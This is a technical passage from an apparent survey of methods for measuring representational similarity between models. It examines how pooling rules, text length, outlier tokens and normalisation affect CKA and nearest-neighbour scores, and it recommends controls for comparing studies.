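Comparing a model with itself can give a low similarity if the two sides use different pooling rules. If we pool these texts by the mean on one side and by the last token on the other, the rows of each centred matrix lie on a single line. Up to scale, P, Q and R are at 1, 1 and −2 on the first line and at −1, 2 and −1 on the second. The correlation between these positions is 0.5, and linear CKA is its square, 0.25, whereas it would be 1 if both sides used the same rule.

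### Generated text compared with images

The most direct experiment on pooling is by Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 Wikipedia captions, each inside a prompt that asked it to imagine seeing the scene. The model wrote 128 tokens for each prompt. They then pooled the final-layer vectors of those tokens in several ways and compared the results with DINOv2's representations of the matching images.

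| Pooling of the generated tokens | Debiased CKA | Mutual kNN, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.154 |
| Maximum | 0.35 | 0.124 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.29 | 0.098 |
| Best single token | 0.29 | 0.091 |

The models, images and captions were the same in every row. The difference of 0.063 in mutual kNN between the first and last rows is nearly half the 0.135 that Koepke and colleagues measured for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. The comparison even favours the single token, because Wang and colleagues picked the position that scored highest.

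Averaging the prompt tokens did not help. Their mean had a debiased CKA of 0.18, about the same as single tokens near the end of the prompt. Causal attention may explain this, because every generated token can attend to the whole caption, while most prompt tokens can attend to only part of it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that generating text gives better representations than reading the caption. A further test shows that this conclusion depends on the pooling rule. It measured the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that the text vectors had in common with DINOv2:

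| Tokens | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Generated text | 0.121 | 0.029 |

Generation raises the score by about half under mean pooling and lowers it by about half under last-token pooling. The drop may be partly due to the 128-token limit, which often cuts off an answer in the middle. One published sample, for example, ends with the word "Now". The last vector may therefore mostly encode how to continue a sentence.

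The average scores higher than any single token, possibly because different tokens contain different parts of the meaning, or because each contains the same meaning plus noise that averaging reduces. Noise reduction alone could produce a large gain. If each token's vector is a one-dimensional signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal, linear CKA against a reference that contains only the signal is 0.5 for a single token and 0.99 for the average of 128 tokens.

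Wang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the advantage of averaging disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of images and captions. This shows that averaging doesn't create similarity between unrelated representations, but it doesn't rule out that averaging removes noise around a meaning every token shares. Their test on images with separate captions for different regions is better evidence that tokens complement one another. Combining the text generated from three captions scored higher than using any one of them.

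If two models encode a text's general meaning similarly but differ in what they encode at each token, mean pooling removes much of the difference. A high score then shows that the models represent whole texts similarly, but it is little evidence that they represent individual tokens similarly.

The advantage of averaging held for other language models, other vision models and answers of up to 512 tokens. It did not always hold when one model processed another's text. When Qwen3 processed text written by OLMo3, a smaller model, Qwen3's alignment with the images rose and then fell as Wang and colleagues averaged over more of the text. They suggest that later tokens added information that conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. OLMo3 had, for example, placed a Dublin power station in Canada.

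### Colour names in five language models

The effect of pooling can also differ between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) compared each model's representations of up to 1,000 English colour names, such as "dull teal", with the colours' positions in CIE-LAB. Distances in this colour space approximate how different two colours look to people. The score was a version of CKA that emphasises nearby inputs. The procedure is the same as for comparing two models, except that a fixed colour space replaces one of them.

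| Model | Mean, best layer | Last token, best layer | Mean, final layer | Last token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.204 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 | 0.078 | 0.095 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.211 | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.223 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.024 | 0.062 |

When the models are ranked by their best layers, Mistral is first under mean pooling and fourth under last-token pooling, while Qwen moves from fifth to second. Maximum pooling gave results similar to mean pooling, with best scores between 0.15 and 0.21. Loyola and colleagues conclude that last-token pooling is unreliable for causal models, and suggest that token position or prompt format may have too strong an effect at the end of a text.

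That explanation doesn't fit Mistral well. Its best last-token score came from layer 0, where attention has not yet acted and each vector depends only on its own token. English colour names usually end in the main colour word, so the last token should be informative at that layer, as it was in Qwen. Word splitting is an unlikely cause for Gemma. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.65 tokens per item for Gemma's tokeniser on lists of everyday things, compared with 2.19 for Llama's and Qwen's.

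Padding could also explain the pattern in the table. To process texts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, on the left for some tokenisers and on the right for others. Code that assumes the wrong side can select padding as the last token. Loyola and colleagues excluded padding from the means and maxima, but if their last-token rule selected padding in three of the five models, it would produce this pattern. Printing the selected token for a few texts would show whether this happened.

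### Class tokens and image patches

In vision transformers, the relation between the class token and the patches changes with model size. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) studied four sizes of DINOv2, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, with register tokens, which are extra tokens where the model can store information about the whole image. They used linear CKA to compare the class token's normal output in the last attention layer with its output when it could draw only on the patches.

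In the two smaller models, the two outputs were almost perfectly aligned. In the two larger ones, this alignment broke down, and in the largest model the registers alone reproduced the normal output better than the patches did. A simple classifier using only the patch-based output also performed poorly in the larger models. Lappe and Giese found a very similar effect in models without registers, where the class token takes over the registers' role.

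Class tokens and averaged patches may give similar representations in small models but quite different ones in large models. The choice between them could therefore change the slope of a plot of similarity against model size. Lappe and Giese compared outputs within one model, so their results do not show how much the similarity score between two models would change. In Wang and colleagues' captioning experiment, averaging text tokens still worked best when DINOv2's class token replaced its averaged patches.

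Comparisons between images and text often use different pooling rules for the two models. The main experiment by Huh and colleagues, for example, used the class token for images and the mean for captions. Some difference is unavoidable because image and text models have different tokens. Even the same rule can produce different kinds of summary. Every vector averaged in BERT can contain information from the whole text, while many of those averaged in a causal model can contain information only from the text up to their own token. This difference may partly explain a low score between an encoder and a causal model.

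### Prompts and special tokens

The wording of a prompt matters most for last-token pooling, because it determines which token comes last. Without a prompt, one caption may end in "station" and another in "1923", and that last word strongly affects the vector. If every text ends with the same words, differences between the last vectors must come from information passed through attention from earlier tokens. This may be why Huh and colleagues recovered their convergence trend under last-token pooling once they wrapped the captions in a prompt. A shared ending would also reduce matches like the ones Wolfram and Schein found between articles that ended with the same invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

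The content of the prompt can also matter. Wang and colleagues chose the instruction to imagine a scene because earlier work had found that it brought language models closer to vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares language models' activations for single words by averaging the last token's vector over text snippets ending in the same word, so that the comparison doesn't rely on any one sentence.

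With chat models, researchers must also choose whether to include the special markers that separate speakers' turns in the training conversations. If they include them, the last token is usually a marker and not the last word of the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) leaves the markers out and uses the vector at the end of the raw text. Either choice is defensible, but scores from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

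Special tokens also enter the mean unless the researcher removes them. In the three-text example, the start marker raises the cosine similarity between P and R from 0.45 to 0.63. It does not affect linear CKA there because all three texts have the same number of tokens, so the marker adds the same vector to each mean and centring subtracts it. When lengths differ, the marker makes up a smaller share of the mean in longer texts, and centring no longer removes it completely. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) argues that the cosine similarity of mean-pooled vectors depends on text length in other ways too. A start token with very large activations can also dominate the mean.

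The choice of tokeniser also affects the mean. If one tokeniser splits "chrysanthemum" into four pieces and another keeps it whole, the word counts four times in the first model's average and once in the second's.

### How pooling bends a curve over layers

Pooling can change the shape of a similarity curve across layers, because information moves between tokens from layer to layer. At layer 0 of a model that adds no position information there, the mean depends only on which tokens the text contains. Two models may agree well at this layer just because the same texts share words. If every text has the same ending, last-token pooling gives them all the same vector at layer 0, so there is no similarity to measure until attention has brought in information from the rest of the text. The same pair of models could therefore give a falling curve under mean pooling and a rising one under last-token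 pooling.

The colour study shows a smaller change of this kind. For Qwen, the score at the best layer was 8.0 times the final-layer score under mean pooling and 3.8 times under last-token pooling. For Llama, the best layer moved from layer 0 to layer 3. In the captioning experiment, alignment with images peaked in late layers for generated tokens and in intermediate layers for prompt tokens.

Usama and Chang measured a steep fall in CKA from earlier to later layers, using only the vector of the last input token. In late layers, a causal model uses that position to prepare its next word, so the models may differ there while still representing the rest of the problem similarly. Repeating the comparison with mean pooling would show whether the fall extends to the rest of the text.

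### Indirect evidence from tasks

Several larger studies compare pooling rules by how well one model's vectors support a task, which is only indirect evidence about similarity between models. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) kept pretrained models fixed and tested each rule on many tasks. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity, and how often the correct next token was among a model's top ten predictions.

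| Model | Sentence similarity, mean | Sentence similarity, last token | Next token, mean | Next token, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 41% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.51 | 61% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.02 | 56% | 91% |

The mean was better for sentence similarity, and the last token was far better for predicting the next token. On image tasks with a small vision transformer, the class token identified bird species more accurately than averaged patches (77% against 71%), but averaged patches were better at recognising scenes (57% against 55%).

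On sentence similarity, last-token pooling failed for Llama and worked moderately well for Mistral, the reverse of the colour study. This suggests that the colour results are not fixed properties of these models. Agarwal's results are also evidence that last-token pooling does not generally fail for Mistral and Gemma. On passages of several hundred tokens, it was slightly better than mean pooling for Llama and slightly worse for Mistral and Gemma, with gaps of less than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

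Ennadir and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the mean's stability. They derive upper bounds on the probability that a small change to the input moves the pooled vector by more than a set amount. For a text of *T* tokens, the bound for the mean is √*T* times smaller than the bound for the last token, so it is ten times smaller for 100 tokens. The proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller change. However, their tests with noisy inputs showed the same pattern.

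Sadeghi and Becker found that last-token pooling was better than maximum pooling for detecting truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. Shani and colleagues clustered words and compared the clusters with human categories, using eight models, eight prompts and four pooling rules. Averaging a word's own tokens gave the most consistent results. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) comes closer to comparing models. It measured properties such as how evenly vectors spread out in two encoders trained with different objectives. Attention-weighted pooling widened the differences between the encoders more than any other rule.

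The pooling rule that works best for a task may not be the right one for comparing models. A trained classifier can use a low-variance direction that separates the labels and ignore everything else, whereas linear CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Two rules can therefore support equally accurate classifiers and still give very different similarity scores. The best rule for a task may also differ between two models, and using the best rule for each would create a mismatch like the one that gave a model a CKA of 0.25 with itself. Choosing the rule that gives the highest similarity score would inflate the result.

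The better pooling rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. Last-token pooling suits testing whether two models prepare similar predictions at the end of a text, and mean pooling suits testing whether they arrange whole texts by content in similar ways. Neither directly tests whether a steering vector will transfer between the models, since researchers often add such a vector at many token positions. Agarwal found that some of the best pooling rules for detecting a property produced steering vectors with almost no effect on the generated text. For predicting transfer, comparing the two models' vectors token by token, at the positions where the steering vector will be added, would be more informative than either pooled score.

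## Text length and outlier tokens

Mean pooling averages more vectors for a long text than for a short one, so the pooled vector depends on the text's length as well as its content. In most transformers, the token vectors are anisotropic, meaning they share a common direction even when the tokens are unrelated. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the tokens but leaves the common direction, so the pooled vectors of long texts are more similar to each other than those of short texts.

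### Why cosine similarity rises with length

Mitra and Kumar calculate the size of this effect in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. They model each token's vector as the same fixed vector μ plus independent noise with variance σ² in each of *d* dimensions.

1. Averaging *T* tokens leaves μ unchanged and shrinks the expected squared length of the noise from σ²*d* to σ²*d*/*T*.
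2. The noise in two unrelated texts is independent, so the dot product of their averages is about ‖μ‖².
3. The squared length of each average is about ‖μ‖² + σ²*d*/*T*.

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

$$\cos\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\rho}{T_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\rho}{T_2}\right)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

The cosine rises when either text gets longer. In Mitra and Kumar's synthetic test, μ has length 10, σ is 1 and *d* is 4,096, so ρ is about 41. The table lists the formula's values for unrelated texts in that setting and in a more anisotropic one.

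| Tokens in the two texts | Synthetic setting, ρ = 41 | Stronger anisotropy, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 100 and 30 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The synthetic setting probably exaggerates the effect. Its expected cosine between two single tokens is 0.02, whereas Mitra and Kumar note that the cosine between unrelated tokens in real models often exceeds 0.5. If the token cosine is 0.5, ρ is 1, and shortening one text from 100 tokens to 30 lowers the cosine between the two texts by about 0.01.

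A difference of 0.01 in average cosine can still matter, because some reported effects are smaller than that. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that conservative Reddit comments had become more alike after late 2022, with average cosine rising by 0.0081. They cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and mean-pooled the token vectors of DeBERTa, an encoder. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. They then replaced every comment in the original analysis with a random one of similar length, which reproduced 81% of the apparent difference in trend between conservative and liberal users.

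Real text also departs from the formula. If we choose ρ to match the measured value at 10 words, the formula predicts 0.993 at 150 words, but the measured value is 0.968. This is probably because the tokens of one text share a topic, and averaging does not remove what they have in common. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the concentration often attributed to length may instead come from pooling over changing content. If so, joining ten unrelated sentences should increase concentration much more than repeating one sentence ten times.

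Text length can distort nearest-neighbour scores between models. Under the formula, the longest texts have the highest cosine with every other text. They would therefore be the nearest neighbours in both models, and mutual kNN would be high even if the models' representations had nothing else in common.

In Mitra and Kumar's idealised setting, linear CKA on pooled vectors largely avoids this problem because centring subtracts μ. The remaining noise is larger for shorter texts, but it mainly affects each text's comparison with itself, which debiased CKA leaves out. Wang and colleagues chose debiased CKA partly for this reason, after finding that adding random noise to averaged token vectors raised ordinary CKA.

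### Code and translated sentences

Several studies report that multilingual models work through English, or that code models work through Python, based on how close other languages' representations lie to those of English or Python. Mitra and Kumar tested whether length could explain such results. They gave four code models 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined Python proximity as a language's cosine similarity with Python minus its average cosine similarity with the other languages. The ratio of the shortest to the longest token count explained between 52% and 75% of the variation in Python proximity across problems. Code structure and the share of tokens in common explained almost no additional variation.

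They found a weaker effect in Mistral-7B on translated sentences. The length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

This is good evidence that length affects the measure, but it doesn't show that the special position of Python or English is an artefact. Mitra and Kumar argue that Python looks central because its programs need the fewest tokens. Their formula implies the opposite, since a shorter text has a lower cosine with everything. With ρ = 1, Java and JavaScript programs of 100 tokens each have an expected cosine of 0.990, while a Python program of 60 tokens has 0.987 with either. Under the formula, shorter programs would make Python look less central than it is, so they can't explain why it looks central. Some of the work they criticise also decoded models' intermediate layers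 into words, which doesn't depend on mean-pooled cosine.

When Mitra and Kumar used linear CKA instead of cosine, similarity across languages was high in several models and Python lost its apparent advantage. They conclude that representations do converge across languages but that no language is privileged, and they recommend CKA as a measure that text length does not affect. However, they computed CKA on individual tokens, so their results do not show that CKA is reliable on mean-pooled vectors. Outlier tokens can distort CKA in both cases.

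### Where outlier tokens come from

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced these extreme activations to one early layer in each model they studied. At that layer, the first token's activations grow to hundreds or thousands of times those of the other tokens, and stay large in later layers. The first token's activation vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Qwen3-4B shows this pattern even though it has no start marker, so the pattern doesn't require a special token.

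Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the mechanism depends on causal attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction, which an early feed-forward block then greatly amplifies. In the models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary became outliers when placed first. Full stops and newlines can become outliers in the same way because they attend mainly to themselves. Another block cancels the large values near the end of the network. In Llama 2 7B, the outliers last from the second layer to the 31st of 32.

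The size of the outliers depends on a model's design and training. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, and the largest activation in the baseline version was 3,818. Adding a second normalisation step to each block reduced this to 520 without harming text prediction. Doubling the training text instead reduced it to 1,848, and turning off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 12,275. Two models can therefore have very different outliers for reasons that have little to do with how they represent content.

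### How one token can determine pooled CKA

The effect on pooled CKA follows from a short derivation. Suppose text *i* has $T_i$ tokens and one of them is an outlier with the same vector *v* in every text. The mean-pooled vector is $v/T_i$ plus a contribution $r_i$ from the other tokens. After centring, it is

$$v\left(\frac{1}{T_i}-\overline{1/T}\right)+(r_i-\bar r)$$

where the bars mark averages over the probe set. If *v* is large enough, the second part is negligible and all the texts lie on one line, at positions given by their inverse token counts. If the same is true of the second model, linear CKA approaches the squared correlation between the two sets of positions:

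$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\mathrm{corr}\left(\frac{1}{T^A},\frac{1}{T^B}\right)^2$$

The content of the texts no longer matters. Two models with the same tokeniser would score close to 1 even if they had nothing else in common.

Real outliers are large enough for this to be a concern. If half the texts have 20 tokens and half have 40, an outlier with 1,000 times the norm of an ordinary token vector contributes 50 times the ordinary norm to the mean of each short text and 25 times to the mean of each long text. The other tokens in a text together contribute at most about the norm of one ordinary token vector. If every text had the same number of tokens, centring would remove the outlier's contribution.

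Different tokenisers change the limit only if they disagree unevenly. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed between tokenisers by about 20% to 50% for most kinds, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. If one tokeniser always produced 1.5 times as many tokens as another, the inverse counts would still correlate perfectly. In this invented example, the tokenisers disagree mainly about numbers:

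| Text | Tokens, model A | Tokens, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | 10 | 10 |
| List of numbers | 20 | 40 |
| Technical sentence | 25 | 30 |
| Paragraph | 40 | 40 |

The squared correlation between the inverse counts is 0.90, so CKA would approach 0.90 for any two models with these tokenisers and large enough outliers.

An outlier in only one of the models usually lowers CKA, which then depends on how much of the second model's variation follows the first model's inverse token counts, probably only a little. Because outliers appear after the first few layers and disappear near the end, a similarity curve over depth could rise and fall sharply without any change in how the models represent content.

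Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found direct evidence that an outlier can dominate the mean. In early tests on causal models, mean-pooled vectors had a cosine near 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random pairs, until he left out the first position.

Adding an outlier vector of length 10,000 to Mitra and Kumar's synthetic setting has the same effect. The expected cosine between unrelated texts rises from 0.71 to 0.996 for texts of 100 tokens, and from 0.42 to 0.999 for texts of 30. Shorter texts are now more similar, so an outlier could in principle make Python look central. If it did, Python proximity should increase as Python programs get relatively shorter, but Mitra and Kumar found that it decreases.

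Even without the first position, Cárdenas Piepereit obtained odd CKA scores for the causal model Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5.

| Measure, middle layers | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mutual kNN | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

He attributes the reversal to a few dimensions with very large activations in the trained models. This is a plausible explanation for their low scores. His 24 pairs of concepts could provide at most 48 inputs. With that many inputs, CKA would average about 0.02 if a single direction dominated each model and those directions were unrelated. The untrained models' high scores can be explained by the small number of inputs, since 48 is far too few for models several hundred dimensions wide.

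These results do not test the derivation itself. A test would require measuring pooled CKA between two causal models on texts of varied length, with and without the outlier tokens. No one seems to have published this comparison.

### CKA on matched tokens

Mitra and Kumar avoided pooling by comparing individual tokens. For each sentence and its translation, they found the tokens spelled the same in both, such as names, numbers and punctuation, and required at least three. For each pair, they stacked these tokens' vectors, all from the same model, into one matrix per language with one row per token. They then computed linear CKA between the two matrices and averaged it over the middle layers. For Mistral-7B, the average score was 0.9997 for both French and German.

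A single outlier row could produce such a score, as another derivation shows. Suppose the same row has length *V* in both matrices and is at right angles to the other *r* rows, whose lengths are at most *s*. Without centring,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+\left(r s^2/V^2\right)^2}$$

even if the other rows have nothing in common. With ten other rows, an outlier ten times as long as the rest guarantees a score of at least 0.99, and one 24 times as long guarantees 0.9997. Centring changes the exact values but not the limit of 1. If Mistral's start marker counted as a shared token, its activations would be large enough to explain the result.

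Two other features of the method could explain the result. Mitra and Kumar's formula for CKA includes no centring step, and they describe the measure as not translation-invariant, which is true only without centring. If they didn't centre the data, the direction shared by all tokens would push the score towards 1, as the common offset did for the four photographs. The comparison also uses very few rows, and with three tokens and a width of 4,096, the chance level is up to 0.999.

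The scores for code are harder to explain this way, because they ranged from 0.52 for a Python-tuned version of CodeLlama-7B to 0.997 for CodeLlama-13B. Programs in different languages probably share more tokens than translated sentences do, which would lower the chance level. Outliers could also contribute to the low scores. If an outlier newline in one program is matched with an ordinary newline in the other, the outliers fall in different rows and centred CKA approaches 1/(*n* − 1)², or 0.003 for 20 tokens. A mixture of good and bad matches would give middling averages and large variation between problems. The two lowest-scoring models did show large variation, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.24, but real differences between programs could produce the same pattern. Checking the lengths of the matched token vectors would show which explanation is right.

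For Mistral, the standard deviation of CKA was at most 0.001 across 870 sentence pairs. A score that varies this little is probably saturated, so it is weak evidence both that French and English representations have converged and that length has no effect on CKA. Length did have some effect on code, where the Python proximity that Mitra and Kumar calculated from CKA for CodeLlama-7B correlated with the length ratio at −0.35.

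### Pooled and full-token similarity in layer fusion

A compression experiment suggests that pooled similarity may work better for some models and token-level similarity for others. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) measured the similarity between layers within a model, grouped the similar ones and kept one layer from each group, which halved the number of layers. They then briefly retrained the smaller models and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

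| Model | Perplexity, mean-pooled | Perplexity, full-token | Variance in the top 5% of token positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.65 | 36.83 | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 35.25 | 41.20 | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.16 | 29.86 | 68.4% |

Usama and Jung conclude that mean pooling discards information that Mistral concentrates in a few positions. They attribute the concentration to sliding-window attention, which limits how many preceding tokens each token can attend to. This is doubtful, because their texts had 128 tokens and the original Mistral-7B had a window of 4,096, which would cover each whole text. Outlier tokens are a better explanation, since the largest activation was 413 in Mistral and below 50 in the other two models. But Sun and colleagues also found outliers in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference between the models remains unexplained.

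The experiment also changed the similarity measure along with the pooling, using cosine similarity between layers for the mean-pooled versions in the table and CKA for the full-token versions. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B with mean pooling throughout, switching from cosine to CKA raised perplexity from 35.01 to 48.92, so the change of measure could explain Qwen's better result with mean pooling. For Mistral, the gap of 2.3 is not much larger than the standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.9 across three runs.

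The outliers also remain when CKA uses every token. Each text's first token becomes its own row, and if two layers both contain the outlier, these rows can push the CKA between them towards 1. Full-token CKA may then mainly separate layers with outliers from layers without them.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the mean. Researchers should still give the model its usual start marker and discard the marker's vector afterwards. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the marker from the input of a model trained with it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The first token should also be left out for models without a start marker. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that their first position also becomes an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants.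 Attention sinks and outlier tokens are usually the same tokens.

Dropping one position may not be enough. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that when the start marker was moved to the 16th position, both the marker and whichever token came first acted as sinks. In a speech-recognition model, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found later tokens whose vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the start marker's. It is safer to drop every token whose vector is many times longer than the text's median, which would also catch outlier full stops and newlines. This rule may remove different tokens from the two models, so researchers should report how many it removes.

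Scaling every token vector to length 1 before averaging keeps all the tokens but gives an outlier no more weight than any other. The cost is that any information in the lengths of the vectors disappears. Scaling the *pooled* vectors works less well. If the outlier dominates, the scaled vector is approximately

$$\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\frac{T_i}{\lVert v\rVert}\,r_i$$

The first term is the same for every text, so centring removes it. But the second term multiplies the remaining content by the token count, so length still affects the result. The formula also suggests why mutual kNN is less sensitive to the size of an outlier. A larger *v* shrinks all distances between texts by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

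Centring is already part of linear CKA, but it is optional for nearest-neighbour scores. Bangachev and colleagues took 30 sets of representations of COCO images and captions, subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the results to length 1. This raised mutual kNN (*k* = 10) for every pair, including pairs of image models. Those models' inputs do not vary in length, so text length can't explain the whole gain. The researchers caution that centring may remove the main shared direction and leave more complex biases in place.

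Length can be one of those remaining biases. When Liu and Shu centred and rescaled the DeBERTa vectors, the average cosine between comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each lie in their own region away from the overall average, so after centring, the comments within each group tend to point in similar directions. Two models could then share neighbours because both group texts by length. Liu and Shu also found that centring with rescaling can reverse a real effect.

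Matching length is more reliable. Liu and Shu divided their comments into five length bands, computed the average cosine in each and averaged the results. The difference between conservative and liberal users fell from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Researchers comparing two models can do the same with a similarity score if each band contains enough inputs. If the models use different tokenisers, texts with equal numbers of words can have unequal numbers of tokens, and cutting texts at the same token count gives the models different passages. Choosing whole texts whose token counts fall within a narrow range for both tokenisers is better. Even then, the texts may contain different numbers of outlier full stops or newlines, and centring won't remove this difference.

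Researchers can also regress each activation dimension on token count, *T*, and compare the residuals. The predictor should include 1/*T*, because an outlier's contribution to the mean is proportional to it. Using only *T* or its logarithm would leave part of that contribution in the residuals. If texts contain several outliers, the predictor should be the number of outliers divided by *T*. Regression can also remove real differences in content. Roberts and colleagues found that essays had about 25% more characters per token than technical papers, so among texts with similar character counts, token count partly reflects the kind of writing.

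Building on Liu and Shu's replacement test, a researcher can check for the effect of length without changing the representations. The researcher shuffles the pairing between two models' representations only among texts with similar token counts. If the similarity score stays well above the score from unrestricted shuffling, length or something closely linked to it accounts for part of the measured similarity.

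## Controls before comparing scores across studies

Shuffling only among texts of similar length tests whether text length explains a similarity score. When two studies disagree, several explanations are usually possible, because the studies differ in inputs, layers, pooling and measures as well as in models. For example, Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models that read captions of ImageNet photographs, while Wu and Khosla found about 0.53 between language models that read web sentences. Both studies used mean pooling and rank correlation, but their inputs differed, so the scores do not show that the first group of models is more alike than the second.

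A sound comparison takes six steps, in this order:

1. Decide whether the claim is about an absolute score, a ranking of model pairs or a trend.
2. Match the inputs, their number, *k*, the rule for choosing layers, the pooling and the estimator, or recompute all scores under one set-up.
3. Compute a floor, which is the score to expect without the relationship of interest.
4. Compute a ceiling from two systems that should agree.
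5. Repeat the comparison with several probe sets and pooling rules.
6. Report how much the results vary.

### Deciding what the claim is

Absolute scores are the hardest results to compare across studies because every setting affects them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adds that similarity has no true scale against which to check a score, and therefore reports only whether there is evidence of convergence beyond chance. Rankings are easier to compare because a setting that raises all scores equally doesn't change the order, as long as every pair of models is measured in the same way.

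A trend in similarity with model size is only reliable if the choice of inputs and pooling affects models of every size equally. This is hard to ensure because width, depth and tokeniser often change with size.

A "weak trend" can mean a small slope or a low correlation, so reporting both avoids ambiguity. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports a correlation of 0.86 between uncorrected linear CKA and language ability. These findings could both be true, because the correlation can be high even when scores barely rise. For example, if scores rise evenly from 0.50 for the weakest model to 0.52 for the strongest, and scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.0034, the correlation is 0.86.

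### Matching the settings or recomputing the scores

The most reliable solution is to rerun all the models under one set-up, which for public models requires only computing time. Researchers can adjust for some mismatches without rerunning the models. Debiased CKA makes scores from different numbers of inputs roughly comparable if the inputs come from the same distribution, and keeping *k*/*n* constant has a similar effect for mutual kNN. No formula converts a mean-pooled score into a last-token score, or a score on dog images into a score on ImageNet.

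If two studies share some models, a researcher can score each pair of shared models under both set-ups and compare the scores. If every shared pair scores about 0.15 lower under the second set-up, a gap of 0.15 between the studies' scores for other models probably comes from the set-up too. If the differences range from 0.05 to 0.25, they vary too much for the researcher to interpret a gap of 0.10.

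To find out which setting is responsible for a difference in scores, the researcher changes one setting at a time. Adding items to a nearest-neighbour test normally gives each input new candidate neighbours and also brings new inputs into the average. Koepke and colleagues separated these effects by scoring the same inputs throughout and adding items only to the gallery of candidate neighbours. Settings can also interact, so it helps to repeat the test starting from each study's set-up. If switching the pooling rule lowers the score by 0.20 on one study's inputs and by 0.05 on the other's, the effect of pooling depends on the inputs and can't be given as a single figure.

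### Floors and ceilings

Floors and ceilings depend on the inputs, layers and pooling, so researchers need to compute them again for each set-up.

Shuffling the pairs gives a baseline for chance similarity. If the researcher searched over layers or pooling rules, each shuffle must repeat the search. Untrained networks with the same architecture as the trained models give a different baseline, which includes similarity due to the architecture and the raw inputs. Shuffling removes that similarity. The 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared include one untrained network, a ResNet-50, which could not provide a baseline for the 17 vision transformers in the set.

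Subtracting untrained models' similarity score from that of trained models is not a valid correction. In Usama and Chang's experiment, untrained language models scored higher than trained ones, so subtraction would give a negative similarity. The comparison shows only that the trained models' score is not evidence that training made them alike.

A low score is easier to interpret when compared with a ceiling. Ding and colleagues set one in their deletion test by comparing copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. Comparing a model with itself doesn't give a useful ceiling, because the score is 1 under almost any set-up.

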